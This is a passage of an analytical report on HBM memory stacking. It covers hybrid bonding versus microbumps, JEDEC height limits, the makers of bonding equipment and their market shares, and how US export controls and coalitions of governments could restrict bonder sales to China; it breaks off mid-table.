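These successes say less about memory than one might expect. Most hybrid-bonded processors have a single bonded layer, while an HBM stack needs sixteen or twenty in a row. Jaesik Lee made the same point about SK hynix's work. Ji-hoon Kim, another SK hynix manager, said in September 2026 that the company will not adopt the method without a yield of 90 to 98% and a lifetime of three to five years, according to Herald Economy's *HBM 수율·수명 충족해야 하이브리드 본딩 도입* (2026). If that yield applies to a finished stack of twenty, the formula $Y = p^{n}$ requires each bond to succeed with a probability of

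$$p = 0.90^{1/20} \approx 0.995 \quad\text{to}\quad p = 0.98^{1/20} \approx 0.999.$$

The process can therefore fail in one to five of every thousand bonds. SK hynix had reportedly verified a twelve-high hybrid-bonded stack by April 2026, but it did not disclose the yield.

### The height limit

For several years, the main argument for hybrid bonding in memory was that stacks with more layers would be too tall without it. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, limited HBM stacks to 720 µm up to HBM3E and to 775 µm for HBM4, which is also the thickness of a standard logic wafer. Jaesik Lee explained that the packaging firm grinds the processor and memory down to bare silicon before attaching a cold plate, so a taller stack would stick up above the processor.

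Reports conflict on when the thickness limit rose to 775 µm. TechPowerUp's *JEDEC Agrees to Relax HBM4 Package Thickness* (2024) reported in March that JEDEC's members had settled on that figure, but they may not have fully settled, since Asia Business Daily's *JEDEC "Next-Generation Standard Nearing Completion"* described continuing disagreement that July. JEDEC published the HBM4 standard in April 2025, and TrendForce's *JEDEC Finalizes HBM4 Standard, Potentially Easing Pressure on Hybrid Bonding Adoption* (2025) gave its nominal thickness as 775 µm for both twelve-high and sixteen-high stacks. Tom's Hardware's overview of hybrid bonding dates the change to January 2026, which is therefore almost certainly wrong.

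JEDEC's announcement does not mention the height, as Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* points out, so the number comes from press reports and SK hynix's account. The January date may come from an undated Semiconductor Engineering article that the overview cites. The article places the revision at "the beginning of this year" and describes HBM4 production in 2026 as still to come, so "this year" was probably 2025.

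ZDNet Korea (2026) is right to describe 775 µm as the existing limit on HBM stack thickness and 900 µm as a proposal. In March, ZDNet Korea's *차세대 HBM '두께 완화' 본격화…삼성·SK 본딩 기술 향방은* reported that JEDEC members were discussing 825 to 900 µm, or more, for 20-layer stacks. *Hybrid Bonding Was HBM4's Headline Upgrade* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the figure for HBM5 had reached 1,000 µm by July. *HBM封裝技術轉向！三星、SK海力士同步決定* (莊) presents 1,000 µm as a change JEDEC has already made, which is hard to reconcile with SK hynix's description of 775 µm as the ceiling in late August.

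JEDEC does not appear to have announced a higher limit. An industry source told ZDNet Korea that important standards have to be in place 12 to 18 months before a product goes on sale. Makers expect to produce HBM4E in 2027, so JEDEC should announce a higher limit fairly soon if it wants one for HBM4E.

Several powerful members want the change. It would let memory makers avoid an expensive new process and keep using the machines they own. TSMC wants it because an accelerator with stacked processor dies is tens of micrometres thicker than a normal one, so the memory beside it can be taller too.

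### Which stacks fit

The height of a stack is approximately

$$H = b + n\,(d + g),$$

where $b$ is the thickness of the base die, $n$ is the number of DRAM dies, $d$ is the thickness of each, and $g$ is the gap below it. Memory makers rarely publish all of these numbers, so some have to be assumptions. Take 60 µm for the base die. For the gap, SK hynix's engineers gave 15 µm in an eight-high stack, and the same value is a reasonable guess for twelve. Jaesik Lee said that sixteen-high HBM4 halves the gap of the twelve-high version, which gives 7.5 µm, and the calculation uses that for twenty as well. The hybrid-bonded stacks have no gap.

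The second column gives the stack height if each die is 30 µm thick, as in the sixteen-high stack that SK hynix showed in January 2026. The other columns give the thickest die that would fit under each height limit, rounded down. All values are in micrometres.

| DRAM dies | Height with 30 µm dies and microbumps | Thickest die, microbumps, limit 775 | Thickest die, microbumps, limit 825 | Thickest die, microbumps, limit 900 | Thickest die, hybrid bonding, limit 775 |
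|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 600 | 44 | 48 | 55 | 59 |
| 16 | 660 | 37 | 40 | 45 | 44 |
| 20 | 810 | 28 | 30 | 34 | 35 |

Stacks of twelve and sixteen dies fit under the current height limit with microbumps. A stack of twenty with 30 µm dies is 35 µm too tall. It would fit with 28 µm dies, so the limit does not strictly rule out microbumps, but thinner dies warp and crack more easily.

Raising the height limit slightly, to 825 µm, would let a maker build a stack of twenty from dies as thick as those SK hynix has already stacked. This agrees with an industry view relayed by ZDNet Korea that 50 µm more would make twenty layers possible without hybrid bonding. At 900 µm, microbumps would allow almost the same die thickness as hybrid bonding does at 775 µm. For a memory maker worried about thin dies, a higher JEDEC limit would help nearly as much as a new generation of machines and cost far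 less.

At twenty layers, the formula makes hybrid-bonded dies about 27% thicker than dies with microbumps. SK hynix's own slides show an advantage of up to 24%, so the assumed gap is probably about right. The real limits are somewhat tighter, because makers need a margin for error and may want a thicker die at the top. Every 20 µm they set aside makes each die in a stack of twenty 1 µm thinner.

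Tom's Hardware reports that the dies in sixteen-high HBM4 are around 50 µm thick. Sixteen dies of that thickness would measure 800 µm even without the base die and gaps, which exceeds the height limit. The figure must be imprecise or refer to something else.

Makers could also mix the methods. An engineer at the materials company Brewer Science told Semiconductor Engineering that companies are exploring stacks in which hybrid bonding joins the dies in pairs, face to face, and microbumps join the pairs. A stack of twenty dies would have ten microbump gaps instead of twenty. With 30 µm dies, it would be 735 µm tall, within today's limit. It would still need TC or similar bonders for half of its layers.

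### Heat, density and cost

Besides reducing a stack's height, hybrid bonding helps heat escape by removing the polymer between dies. SK hynix's slides claim about 35% less thermal resistance than MR-MUF at twenty layers, and Samsung claims more than 20% less than thermocompression. Raising JEDEC's height limit would not provide this benefit. But both companies are developing ways to cool a stack without changing how they bond it. Samsung's Heat Path Block adds pillars that carry heat out. SK hynix's iHBM puts heat-conducting blocks in the base die, where the connection to the processor gets hottest, and the company claims a reduction of more than 30%. The vendors' percentages are based on different measures, so they can't be used to rank the options. Neither cooling design is likely to reach mass production before 2028.

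The number of connections may be a firmer reason to adopt hybrid bonding than the height limit. Semiconductor Engineering puts the contact pitch of HBM4 at 10 µm, about the finest that microbumps can achieve. SK hynix gives 30 µm for its current process and expects hybrid bonding to take it below 18 µm. Its figure is more credible because it makes the product, and 30 µm leaves microbumps plenty of room to shrink. At that pitch, 20,000 contacts need only 18 of the roughly 140 square millimetres that an HBM4 stack covers. Doubling the number of data lines to 4,096, as makers expect around HBM5 or HBM5E, might double that area. The dies would still have room, but vertical connections take up space that could hold memory cells, so makers have a reason to pack the connections more tightly. The sources that Zafar relays say HBM5E will need hybrid bonding for this reason, whatever the height limit.

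Despite these benefits, hybrid bonding costs more than microbumps. As long as one supplier can meet NVIDIA's requirements with microbumps, a competitor using the more expensive process has to match that supplier's price. NVIDIA is also not pressing for taller stacks at the moment. Zafar reports that talks about sixteen-high memory have gone quiet and that HBM4E could stay at twelve layers. Herald Economy cites a TrendForce report that NVIDIA may even use eight-high stacks in Rubin Ultra, the accelerator it plans for late 2027, instead of the twelve-high HBM4E it first wanted. A twelve-high stack fits easily within the height limit without hybrid bonding.

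### When memory makers expect to switch

Forecasts of when memory makers will adopt hybrid bonding have often been wrong. In May 2025, Samsung publicly committed to using it for HBM4, but microbumps remained the standard method. Samsung still has the most ambitious plans for hybrid bonding of the three makers. It has given customers hybrid-bonded samples based on HBM4 and wants to sell some hybrid-bonded HBM4E, according to 서 in *삼성전자, 온양 가동 1년 앞당겼다…HBM '적층 전쟁'*. It will make its first HBM4E with thermocompression and test until 2027 whether hybrid bonding is ready for mass production.

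| Forecaster | Use in HBM | Reported by | What the forecaster sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Part of HBM4E, with tests through 2027 | 서 | HBM |
| Pax Wang, UMC | Stacks of 18 or 20, perhaps HBM4E | Semiconductor Engineering | Contract chipmaking |
| SK hynix | HBM5 at the earliest | Tom's Hardware | HBM, made with MR-MUF |
| Counterpoint Research | Full-scale production with HBM5, about 2029–2030 | Tom's Hardware | Market research |
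| Hanmi Semiconductor | Mass production in 2029–2030 | ZDNet Korea | TC bonders; it is also developing hybrid bonders |
| Unnamed industry sources | HBM5E | Zafar | Unknown |
| DIGITIMES | Possibly later than HBM5 | Chiang | Trade news and research |

Hanmi has the clearest interest in memory makers adopting hybrid bonding late. It holds more than 70% of the market for HBM TC bonders, according to 김 of the Korean news agency Newspim, and each HBM generation that keeps microbumps brings it more orders. The prediction that a 900 µm limit could delay hybrid bonding by five years appeared in a ZDNet Korea article about Hanmi's new products, so it deserves some suspicion. Hanmi is also hedging, with plans to show a prototype of its second-generation hybrid bonder in 2026 and open a factory for hybrid bonders in the first half of 2027.

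SK hynix has an interest too, since MR-MUF is its strength, but its purchases of bonders fit its forecast. In March 2026, industry sources said it had ordered its first hybrid bonding system for mass production, a single line of Applied Materials and Besi tools for about 20 billion won ($15 million). *SK hynix hybrid bonding push signals next phase of HBM packaging race* (Yu, 2026) shows a hybrid bonder from the Korean firm Hanwha Semitech under evaluation on an SK hynix production line. A company planning to convert its factories within a year or two would order many more machines.

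Samsung will most likely sell small volumes of hybrid-bonded memory around 2028, with large-scale use beginning in 2029 or 2030. Forecasters' agreement on 2029 or 2030 is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all work from the same product roadmaps, which have slipped before. If JEDEC allows a height of 900 µm or more and NVIDIA stays with shorter stacks, large-scale use beginning in the early 2030s is quite plausible. An earlier date would probably require Samsung to reach a high yield and win large orders, which would put pressure on SK hynix to follow.

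Hybrid bonding could also enter memory through stacks placed on top of the processor instead of beside it. The height limit doesn't apply to these stacks because they don't have to match the processor's height. Samsung is developing one, called zHBM, that uses hybrid copper bonds, according to 서 (2026) in *삼성전자, GPU·메모리 '한 몸'으로…차세대 AI 반도체 공략*. Micron has a similar project, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron plans to use wafer bonding and High-NA EUV for next-gen DRAM*, and separately plans to use wafer bonding to make the DRAM itself, two process generations from now. In a stack on top of the processor, the processor's heat has to pass through the memory, and neither company has shown that it can solve this problem in a product.

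## Who makes bonders, and which governments could withhold them?

South Korean firms make most of the TC bonders that stack HBM. Besi, in the Netherlands, leads in hybrid bonders that place single dies, and Austrian and Japanese firms lead in machines that join whole wafers. TC bonders for processor packages come from a wider range of countries. Which government has leverage therefore depends on the type of machine. South Korea has the strongest position today because its machines stack the HBM now on sale.

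| Supplier | Headquarters | Assembly | Machines | Main customers | Latest share or standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanmi Semiconductor | Incheon, South Korea | South Korea | TC bonders for HBM and processors | SK hynix, Micron | 71.2% of HBM TC bonder revenue, January–September 2025 |
| SEMES | Cheonan, South Korea | South Korea | TC bonders for HBM | Samsung, its parent | 13.1% on the same measure |
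| Hanwha Semitech | Seongnam, South Korea | South Korea | TC bonders for HBM | SK hynix | Part of the last 4.5% |
| ASMPT | Singapore | Singapore, Malaysia, China | TC bonders for processors and HBM; hybrid bonders | Packaging firms, processor makers, SK hynix | 5.6% in HBM; claims the lead in processors |
| Yamaha Robotics (Shinkawa) | Tokyo area, Japan | Japan | TC bonders | Samsung | 5.6% in HBM |
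| Toray Engineering | Tokyo, Japan | Japan | TC bonders | Memory and processor makers | Small in HBM |
| Kulicke & Soffa | Singapore | Singapore, China | TC bonders for processors | Processor makers, packaging firms | Small in HBM |
| Besi | Duiven, Netherlands | Mainly Malaysia | Die-to-wafer hybrid bonders; some TC bonders | TSMC, Intel | Leads in die-to-wafer |
| Applied Materials | Santa Clara, United States | United States, Singapore | Surface preparation for hybrid bonding | SK hynix, jointly with Besi | Sells a joint system with Besi |
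| EV Group | St. Florian am Inn, Austria | Austria | Wafer-to-wafer and temporary bonders | Image-sensor and memory makers | Usually ranked first in wafer-to-wafer |
| Tokyo Electron | Tokyo, Japan | Japan | Wafer-to-wafer and temporary bonders | Image-sensor and memory makers | EV Group's main rival |
| SUSS | Garching, Germany | Germany, Taiwan | Temporary and wafer-to-wafer bonders | Memory makers | Smaller in wafer-to-wafer |

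The assembly column is the least certain. Toolmakers seldom say which factory builds which model, so it lists the countries where each firm makes this general kind of equipment.

Assembly sites matter because export licences normally cover goods leaving the country that issues them. A machine that Besi ships from Malaysia to China never passes through Dutch customs. The Dutch government could still restrict the designs, software and technical help that Besi sends from Europe, but that is slower and easier to dispute than stopping a machine at the border.

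It is even harder to tell which government could control ASMPT's sales. According to ASMPT's *Announcement Of 2026 Unaudited Interim Results* (2026), the company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange and leads its packaging research from Singapore. It earned 42.2% of its revenue in China in the first half of 2026, up from 38.1% a year earlier, and it attributes the rise mainly to wire and die bonders. This reliance on Chinese customers gives Beijing a way to punish the company for joining an embargo. If ASMPT assembled TC bonders at a Chinese plant for a Chinese customer, no finished machine would cross a border, and a foreign government could restrict only the parts and know-how.

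### What Hanmi's 71.2% measures

Press reports often give Hanmi 71.2% of "the TC bonder market". The number comes from the research firm TechInsights, and Hanmi publicised it in December 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (2025) gives the definition: revenue from TC bonders for HBM, over the first three quarters of 2025. Hanmi's revenue on that measure was $247.7 million, so the whole market was worth about

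$$\frac{\$247.7\ \text{million}}{0.712} \approx \$348\ \text{million}.$$

That puts SEMES at about $46 million, ASMPT and Yamaha Robotics at just under $20 million each, and everyone else together at $16 million.

Later articles dropped the definition. ZDNet Korea in February 2026 and Digital Today, in a report on Hanmi's annual results, both repeated the 71.2% without saying which months it covered. ZDNet Korea also left out the restriction to HBM, which makes a large difference. Saroha's estimate for TC bonders of every kind in 2025 was about $850 million. Hanmi's total revenue in the fourth quarter was 83.0 billion won, or about $56 million, according to Digital Today. Even if all of that came from TC bonders, the year's total would be about $304 million, or 36% of Saroha's market. (The two research firms may count differently, so 36% is only a rough ceiling.)

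Two other figures for Hanmi's share come from the Korean newspaper Chosun. TrendForce's *Rising HBM Production by Samsung and SK Hynix Energizes Korea's TC Bonder* (2024) cites 65%, and TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* (2025) cites 90%. The 90% covers only bonders for HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, so the figures should not be read as a rise followed by a fall. Samsung was slow to win large HBM3E orders and buys many of its bonders from its own subsidiary, so a count limited to HBM3E probably leaves out much of Hanmi's competition.

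The shares also change quickly. Three memory makers place nearly all the orders, so one large order from any of them can change the ranking below first place. Hanmi's revenue halved between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. SK hynix ordered seven ASMPT machines in November, after the period that TechInsights measured. Micron has been buying more from Hanmi, and The Asia Business Daily's *Micron Sweeps Up TC Bonders* reports that Hanmi's chairman attended the groundbreaking of Micron's new HBM plant in Singapore.

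Hanwha Semitech shows the same problem. TrendForce called it a major supplier of TC bonders to SK hynix in 2025, but the TechInsights figures leave at most a 4.5% share for Hanwha and all the other small suppliers combined. Both can be true if Hanwha had won orders that it had not yet booked as revenue.

Hanmi and Hanwha are also fighting over patents on TC bonders. Wang (2026), in *Hanmi, Hanwha clash in court over HBM equipment patents*, reports that they appeared in a Seoul court in July 2026. A clear win for Hanmi could force Hanwha to redesign its machine or stop selling it, and SK hynix would lose one of its alternative suppliers. The win would hardly change governments' leverage, since both firms are under South Korean jurisdiction. A Korean judgment also would not stop a Chinese toolmaker from building a similar machine for the Chinese market.

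### How the leader changes with the market

| Market | Leader | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TC bonders for HBM3E, early 2025 | Hanmi | 90%, from a press report |
| TC bonders for HBM, January–September 2025 | Hanmi | 71.2% of revenue, from TechInsights |
| TC bonders of all kinds, installed by mid-2025 | ASMPT | More than 500 machines, by its own count |
| TC bonders that join chips to substrates | ASMPT | Its own claim, supported by large orders |
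| Die-to-wafer hybrid bonders | Besi | The judgment of a market analyst |
| Wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonders | EV Group | Its usual ranking in the industry |

On an earnings call in mid-2025, ASMPT (2025) claimed the largest installed base of TC bonders. This is consistent with TechInsights' figures, because ASMPT's count includes machines for processors and goes back many years, while TechInsights measured nine months of sales for memory. The installed base is more useful for estimating how much existing machines can produce, while recent revenue is more useful for assessing a ban on new sales.

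Companies' descriptions of their own positions are much less useful. In its 2025 interim results, ASMPT (2025) said that new orders had reinforced its leadership in HBM, but TechInsights put its share of that market at 5.6% for roughly the same period.

ASMPT's claim to lead in processors is better supported. Besides the July 2026 order for more than 50 machines that join chips to substrates, it reports a bulk order from a large chipmaker for equipment to make processors used in personal computers and in running AI models. But *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급…양산 라인 확보* (이, 2026) reports that Hanmi has begun competing with it by supplying bonders for 2.5D packaging to a Taiwanese foundry. They are the first Korean machines of this type to pass a Taiwanese foundry's tests for volume production. The article doesn't name the foundry, though TSMC is the obvious candidate. The order was reportedly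 for at least ten machines, so this is more than a trial.

Besi has few serious competitors so far in die-to-wafer hybrid bonding. Raaijmakers's *Besi and ASMPT still far ahead in ever crowdier hybrid-bonding market* (2025) quotes Saroha, an analyst at the research firm Yole Group, who calls Besi the frontrunner and describes its lead as "an open secret". Besi works closely with Intel and TSMC. CNA's *Besi says ASML is not hybrid bonding rival* (2026) reports that Besi's orders for hybrid bonders in the first nine months of 2026 were more than double those in all of 2025.

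ASMPT is the nearest alternative. It received its first order for an HBM hybrid bonder in 2024, according to TrendForce's *HBM Hybrid Bonder Demand Reportedly Rising in 2H25* (2025). Two years later, ASMPT said its work with memory and processor customers had reached the sampling stage, in which customers make test pieces but have not yet approved the machine for production.

South Korea is trying to catch up. Raaijmakers (2026), in *Korea's hybrid-bonding push targets Besi*, counts four Korean projects that aim to reduce dependence on Besi, a Dutch firm. TrendForce names LG Electronics, SEMES and Hanwha Semitech as developers, and Hanmi is building a factory for its own hybrid bonders. With four projects competing, and Samsung and SK hynix having good reasons to help, at least one is fairly likely to produce a usable machine, though not necessarily soon.

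In October 2026, SemiAnalysis suggested that ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, was also developing a hybrid bonder. ASML has not confirmed this. CNA reports that Besi's chief executive denied any rivalry and said the two firms were working together on placing chips more precisely. Who is right may not matter for export policy, because Besi is also Dutch and an ASML bonder would weaken its position without weakening the Dutch government's.

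Wafer-to-wafer bonding has been used in volume production for longer, because makers of image sensors and flash memory adopted it before AI chips needed it. EV Group, Tokyo Electron and SUSS are established suppliers. Their wafer-to-wafer machines matter little for stacking HBM today, but the three firms also make the temporary bonders used in thinning DRAM wafers. Austria, Japan and Germany, rather than South Korea, could therefore restrict those machines as another way to obstruct HBM production.

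### Who owns Besi

Besi's position has made it a takeover target. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker that had worked with Besi on hybrid bonding since 2020, bought 9% of its shares in April 2025 and became its largest shareholder. Besi's *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. Announces That It Has Taken Note* (2025) relayed Applied's assurances that it would not seek a board seat and had no plans to buy more shares.

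Takeover talks began within months, in mid-2025. According to Vinn and Crowley (2026), in *BESI suscite l'intérêt des repreneurs face à l'envolée de la demande d'emballage*, another American toolmaker, Lam Research, was among those who spoke to Besi, and Applied was potentially interested. Besi was then worth about €14 billion. The talks paused in early 2026, when the United States and the European Union fell out over Greenland, and later resumed. These details come from unnamed people close to the talks. Techzine's *American chip companies want to acquire Dutch BESI* (2026) adds that Besi wanted to stay independent and that a sale would need a Dutch national security review.

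On 26 October 2026, Applied said it would raise its minority stake in BESI from 9% to about 20%, as CNA's *Applied Materials to raise BESI stake to about 20%* (2026) reports. The purchase was subject to US antitrust review. Evertiq's *Applied Materials to increase strategic Investment in Besi* (2026) still described the increase as under way on 6 November.

Applied again says that it wants no board seat and does not intend to go further. Its similar statement in April 2025 held for eighteen months, so this one is not much of a guarantee. Besi's lower share price may also tempt other buyers. The shares roughly halved between June and late October, and the company expected higher costs in the fourth quarter, mainly for strategic advice, according to Boursorama's *Besi double ses commandes mais sa prévision du T4 déçoit* (2026). That advice may have concerned Applied's purchase or a defense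 against another buyer.

A 20% stake makes Besi less likely to defy US policy, because its largest shareholder and closest partner has to follow that policy. The stake does not make Besi an American company or give the US government authority over it. A full takeover would increase US influence further and could leave the Dutch government with less say over its own leading bonder maker, a risk that a security review would presumably examine.

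### American and other foreign parts

The United States has no large maker of TC bonders for HBM, so its influence depends mostly on partnerships and parts. The clearest case is Kinex, the hybrid bonding system that Applied and Besi sell together. Applied's equipment processes the wafers and chips, and Besi's places the dies, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Applied Materials makes strategic investment in BE Semiconductor Industries*. A buyer who lost access to Applied's half could still place dies with Besi's machine, but would need other equipment to clean and activate the surfaces. EV Group, SUSS and Tokyo Electron all know how to do that. Washington could therefore withhold the integrated system fairly easily, but would find it harder to block Besi's stand-alone machines.

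The American contribution could grow. Evertiq reports that Besi and Applied are extending their work to thermocompression (TC) and to several ways of placing dies on wafers and panels. If a future Besi TC bonder contains a module from Applied, the United States will gain leverage over a type of machine where it now has little.

Washington has more direct power over Kulicke & Soffa, which is based in Singapore but incorporated in Pennsylvania and listed in New York. However, the company is a small supplier of bonders for HBM, so withholding its machines alone would achieve little.

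ASMPT, by contrast, has sold an American business. In May 2026, Applied Materials agreed to buy NEXX, an ASMPT subsidiary in Massachusetts that makes deposition equipment for packaging (Applied Materials, 2026). The sale closed on 3 June. NEXX did not make bonders, so the sale does not change what goes into ASMPT's machines, but it leaves the company with one fewer American business that Washington could threaten.

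An ordinary bonder needs cameras, motors, position sensors, heaters and a control computer. The computer is the part most likely to depend on US technology, since most industrial computers run on processors designed by US firms. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government can claim jurisdiction over a whole machine because it contains such a chip, even if a Korean firm assembled it in Incheon.

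A government can have a legal claim over bonders without being able to stop their production. Processors for industrial computers are widely available, and a toolmaker that builds a few hundred machines a year could store several years' supply in one room. If Hanmi complied with a US rule, it would be because it feared fines or losing Micron as a customer, not because it had run out of chips. Specialised parts could give a government more leverage if only one or two firms made them and replacing them meant redesigning the bond head. The best position sensors come largely from European firms such as Heidenhain in Germany and Renishaw in Britain, so Washington might not have that leverage. Outsiders can't easily judge how much any one bonder depends on such a part, because toolmakers treat their parts lists as trade secrets.

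The United States can probably claim authority over many foreign bonders and can cause problems for firms that ignore it. It would still need the host governments to cooperate, because they control the factories, see the shipping documents and can inspect the goods.

### The smallest coalition for each machine

A coalition of governments can stop most current bonder sales and still fail if a supplier outside it is ready to expand. The table shows which governments could stop most sales at first, and which others would have to join to keep established suppliers from filling the gap. It leaves out Chinese toolmakers because no such coalition could bind them.

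| Type | Could stop most current sales | Would also have to join | Likely replacement if one government abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC bonders for HBM | South Korea | Singapore, Japan | ASMPT or Yamaha Robotics; Hanmi if South Korea abstained |
| TC bonders for processors | Probably Singapore and South Korea | Netherlands, Japan | Hanmi, ASMPT or Besi |
| Die-to-wafer hybrid bonders | Netherlands | Singapore; later South Korea | ASMPT |
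| Wafer-to-wafer bonders | Probably Austria and Japan | Germany | Tokyo Electron or EV Group |

Two South Korean companies, Hanmi and SEMES, together had 84.3% of revenue from TC bonders used in HBM. SEMES may mainly serve its parent and be unwilling to supply foreign buyers, but even if it is excluded from the market, Hanmi has 82% of the remaining revenue ($71.2/86.9$). Seoul can therefore stop most sales by itself. It also has close to a veto over joint restrictions, because all other governments combined could block less than 16% of total sales.

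But South Korea would have trouble keeping bonders from China on its own for long. Singapore-based ASMPT already builds TC bonders in quantity for processors, and it could probably adapt some of that production for memory within a year or two. Its HBM bonder sales would have to grow almost thirteenfold by value to replace Hanmi's worldwide, but Chinese memory makers need only a fraction of the world's supply. Singapore's cooperation would therefore matter most after South Korea's, followed by Japan's.

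Hanmi might also stop selling to China even without a Korean ban. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) relays an unconfirmed Chinese report that the company told customers in China it would stop shipping TC bonders. If the report was true, Hanmi had decided that its business elsewhere was worth more than its Chinese sales. ASMPT might decide differently because so much of its revenue comes from China.

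For processors, withholding bonders would require more governments and have less effect. ASMPT seems to lead, and both it and Kulicke & Soffa are headquartered in Singapore. Hanmi has now qualified its machines in Taiwan, and Besi and Toray Engineering also make TC bonders, so four governments would have to agree. Even then, some packaging firms could fall back on flip-chip bonders, which use an older method that works for many products.

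Withholding die-to-wafer hybrid bonders currently takes fewer governments than withholding any other type. The Dutch government could stop most sales if its rules covered the machines Besi ships from Malaysia, or if Malaysia cooperated. If the Netherlands refused, Washington could still withhold Applied's half of the joint system and use the partnership to put pressure on Besi. If Singapore refused, ASMPT would have a strong reason to finish its machine, because it would have customers with no other supplier. South Korea will also have to join if a Korean hybrid bonder passes its tests at SK hynix or Samsung.

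Austria and Japan probably make most wafer-to-wafer bonders, though this estimate is based on how the firms are usually ranked, not on comparable sales figures. If Austria alone withheld bonders, Japan's Tokyo Electron, which is much larger than Austria's EV Group, could raise production quickly. National governments make export licensing decisions in the European Union, so Austria, Germany and the Netherlands would each have to agree to refuse their own firms' sales.

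All of these coalitions work through export controls, which suit a policy aimed at China better than one aimed at the whole world. An export ban would not cover Hanmi's sales to SK hynix factories in South Korea or SEMES's sales to Samsung's Korean plants. A worldwide freeze on new bonders would also need a Korean law against domestic sales, imposed on two of the country's most important companies. If Seoul banned only exports, Micron would lose access to Hanmi's machines for its plants outside South Korea while its two Korean competitors kept buying them.

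## What do export controls on bonding cover now?

US export controls restrict HBM itself and several of the machines a Chinese firm would need to make it, but they mostly don't cover bonders. A supplier needs a US licence to sell any Chinese buyer the best tools for etching TSVs. Whether it needs one to sell a bonder depends on the buyer, where the supplier is headquartered and which country the machine ships from. Hanmi, the largest supplier of TC bonders for HBM, doesn't need a licence if it ships from South Korea.

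Most of these provisions come from *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, and a further rule amended it in January 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The thresholds and results below come from the December text, so a company planning a sale now would have to check them against the current version.

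### The tools that make and expose TSVs

The December rule added two kinds of dry etching machine, which remove silicon with reactive gases. They match the two groups of extra steps in making an HBM wafer. A control list entry applies only to machines that meet all its conditions.

| Entry | What the machine does | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 3B001.c.4 | Etches the holes that become TSVs | Removes more than 7 µm of silicon per minute; depth varies by no more than 2% across the wafer; holes are at least ten times as deep as they are wide |
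| 3B001.c.3 | Removes silicon from the back of the wafer until the TSVs show | At least two independent radio-frequency sources and two independent gas sources; corrects for uneven thickness after grinding; detects when the TSVs are exposed |

The licence requirement covers every buyer in China and Macau. A foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment extends it to many machines made outside the United States, but exporters in 33 listed countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, are exempt unless they have a Chinese parent company. South Korea is not listed, so a Korean firm would need a US licence to ship a TSV etcher to China unless South Korea had equivalent controls of its own.

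The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the speed and evenness conditions because high-volume production needs both. A slower machine can still make the holes. At 7 µm per minute, a hole 50 µm deep takes about seven minutes. At 5 µm per minute it takes ten, and the machine falls outside 3B001.c.4. A Chinese memory maker could make up the difference by buying 40% more of the slower machines. (Another entry, 3B993.c.3, may still catch some of them, because it describes dry etchers by their power supply, gas valves and temperature control, whatever they etch. That entry applies only to certain listed buyers.)

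The rule also requires a licence to send China some of the software for designing packages with several chips. So the United States restricts steps before and after bonding, but the Bureau does not discuss why bonding is missing in its explanation of the rule. One plausible reason is that the United States has less leverage over bonding, since American firms are among the leaders in etching tools but no large American firm makes TC bonders for HBM.

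### Where bonders fall on the US list

None of the six equipment entries in the December rule mentions TC bonders or hybrid bonders. The two new entries, 3B993 and 3B994, cover less sensitive tools for ion implantation, etching, deposition, lithography, annealing, cleaning and measurement. Machines for assembling chips fall under an older entry, 3B991, which the United States controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. An ordinary sale to China under that entry needs no licence.

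Two descriptions within 3B991 might fit a bonder. The first, 3B991.b.3.a, covers computer-controlled die bonders that are specially designed for "hybrid integrated circuits", have a stage that travels more than 37.5 mm in each direction, and place dies to within 10 µm. A modern TC bonder easily meets the two numerical conditions. "Hybrid integrated circuit" is an older term, unrelated to hybrid bonding, for a unit that combines bare chips or other components into one circuit. An HBM stack might arguably qualify, but so might many other products.

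The better fit is 3B991.b.3.b, which covers computer-controlled equipment for "producing multiple bonds in a single operation". A TC bonder joins thousands of microbumps each time it presses down a die. The entry gives beam lead, chip carrier and tape bonders as examples, all much older machines, but it isn't limited to them.

It is less clear whether the description covers the other methods. In hybrid bonding and the original form of MR-MUF, the metal joints form later, in an oven, so a supplier could argue that neither method's bonder produces multiple bonds. The argument would be weaker for Advanced MR-MUF, in which the bonder fuses each die's bumps as it places the die.

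The classification matters even though 3B991 is a weak control. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the foreign direct product rule for listed Chinese firms does not apply to a machine that fits none of the equipment entries. If bonders fell outside 3B991, a foreign supplier could sell them even to the listed firms without a US licence, as long as the machines contained little American content.

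By contrast, a strict official could try to place newer, fluxless TC bonders under entry 3B993.p.3. That entry covers equipment designed for "dry surface oxide removal preclean", and these bonders also remove oxide by a dry method. This would bring much tighter rules for some buyers, but it would be a stretch, since the bonders' main purpose is to join dies and the entry came from a set of tools for making wafers.

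Export controls are as light on wafer thinning as on bonding. Entry 3B991.b.1.k covers special equipment for working on the backs of wafers thinner than 100 µm and then separating them. HBM wafers are far thinner than that, but a Chinese firm outside the listed group can still buy this equipment without a licence unless another restriction applies.

### Three sales to a Chinese firm

The Entity List names foreign organisations that need special permission to receive US goods. Some entries carry a mark called Footnote 5, for firms that the Bureau believes support, or could support, China's production of advanced chips. The foreign direct product rule for these firms covers a machine through the following chain:

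1. A bonder contains a computer chip.
2. The factory that made or packaged the chip used at least one important tool.
3. That tool was the product of US technology or software.

The Bureau presumes that any chip meets the test, so a supplier that finds even one in its machine must treat it as a warning sign and resolve the concern before selling. In practice, US law covers every modern bonder, but coverage does not by itself mean that a machine needs a licence. A separate provision, section 744.11(a)(2)(v), determines which covered machines need one, based on the exporter's location and headquarters.

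In December 2024, South Korea and the Netherlands were in Country Group A:5, which consists of close US partners. Singapore was in A:6, and Malaysia was in neither group. The table applies to a bonder that falls under 3B991, has little American content, and goes to a chipmaker in China.

| Sale | Buyer without Footnote 5 | Buyer with Footnote 5 |
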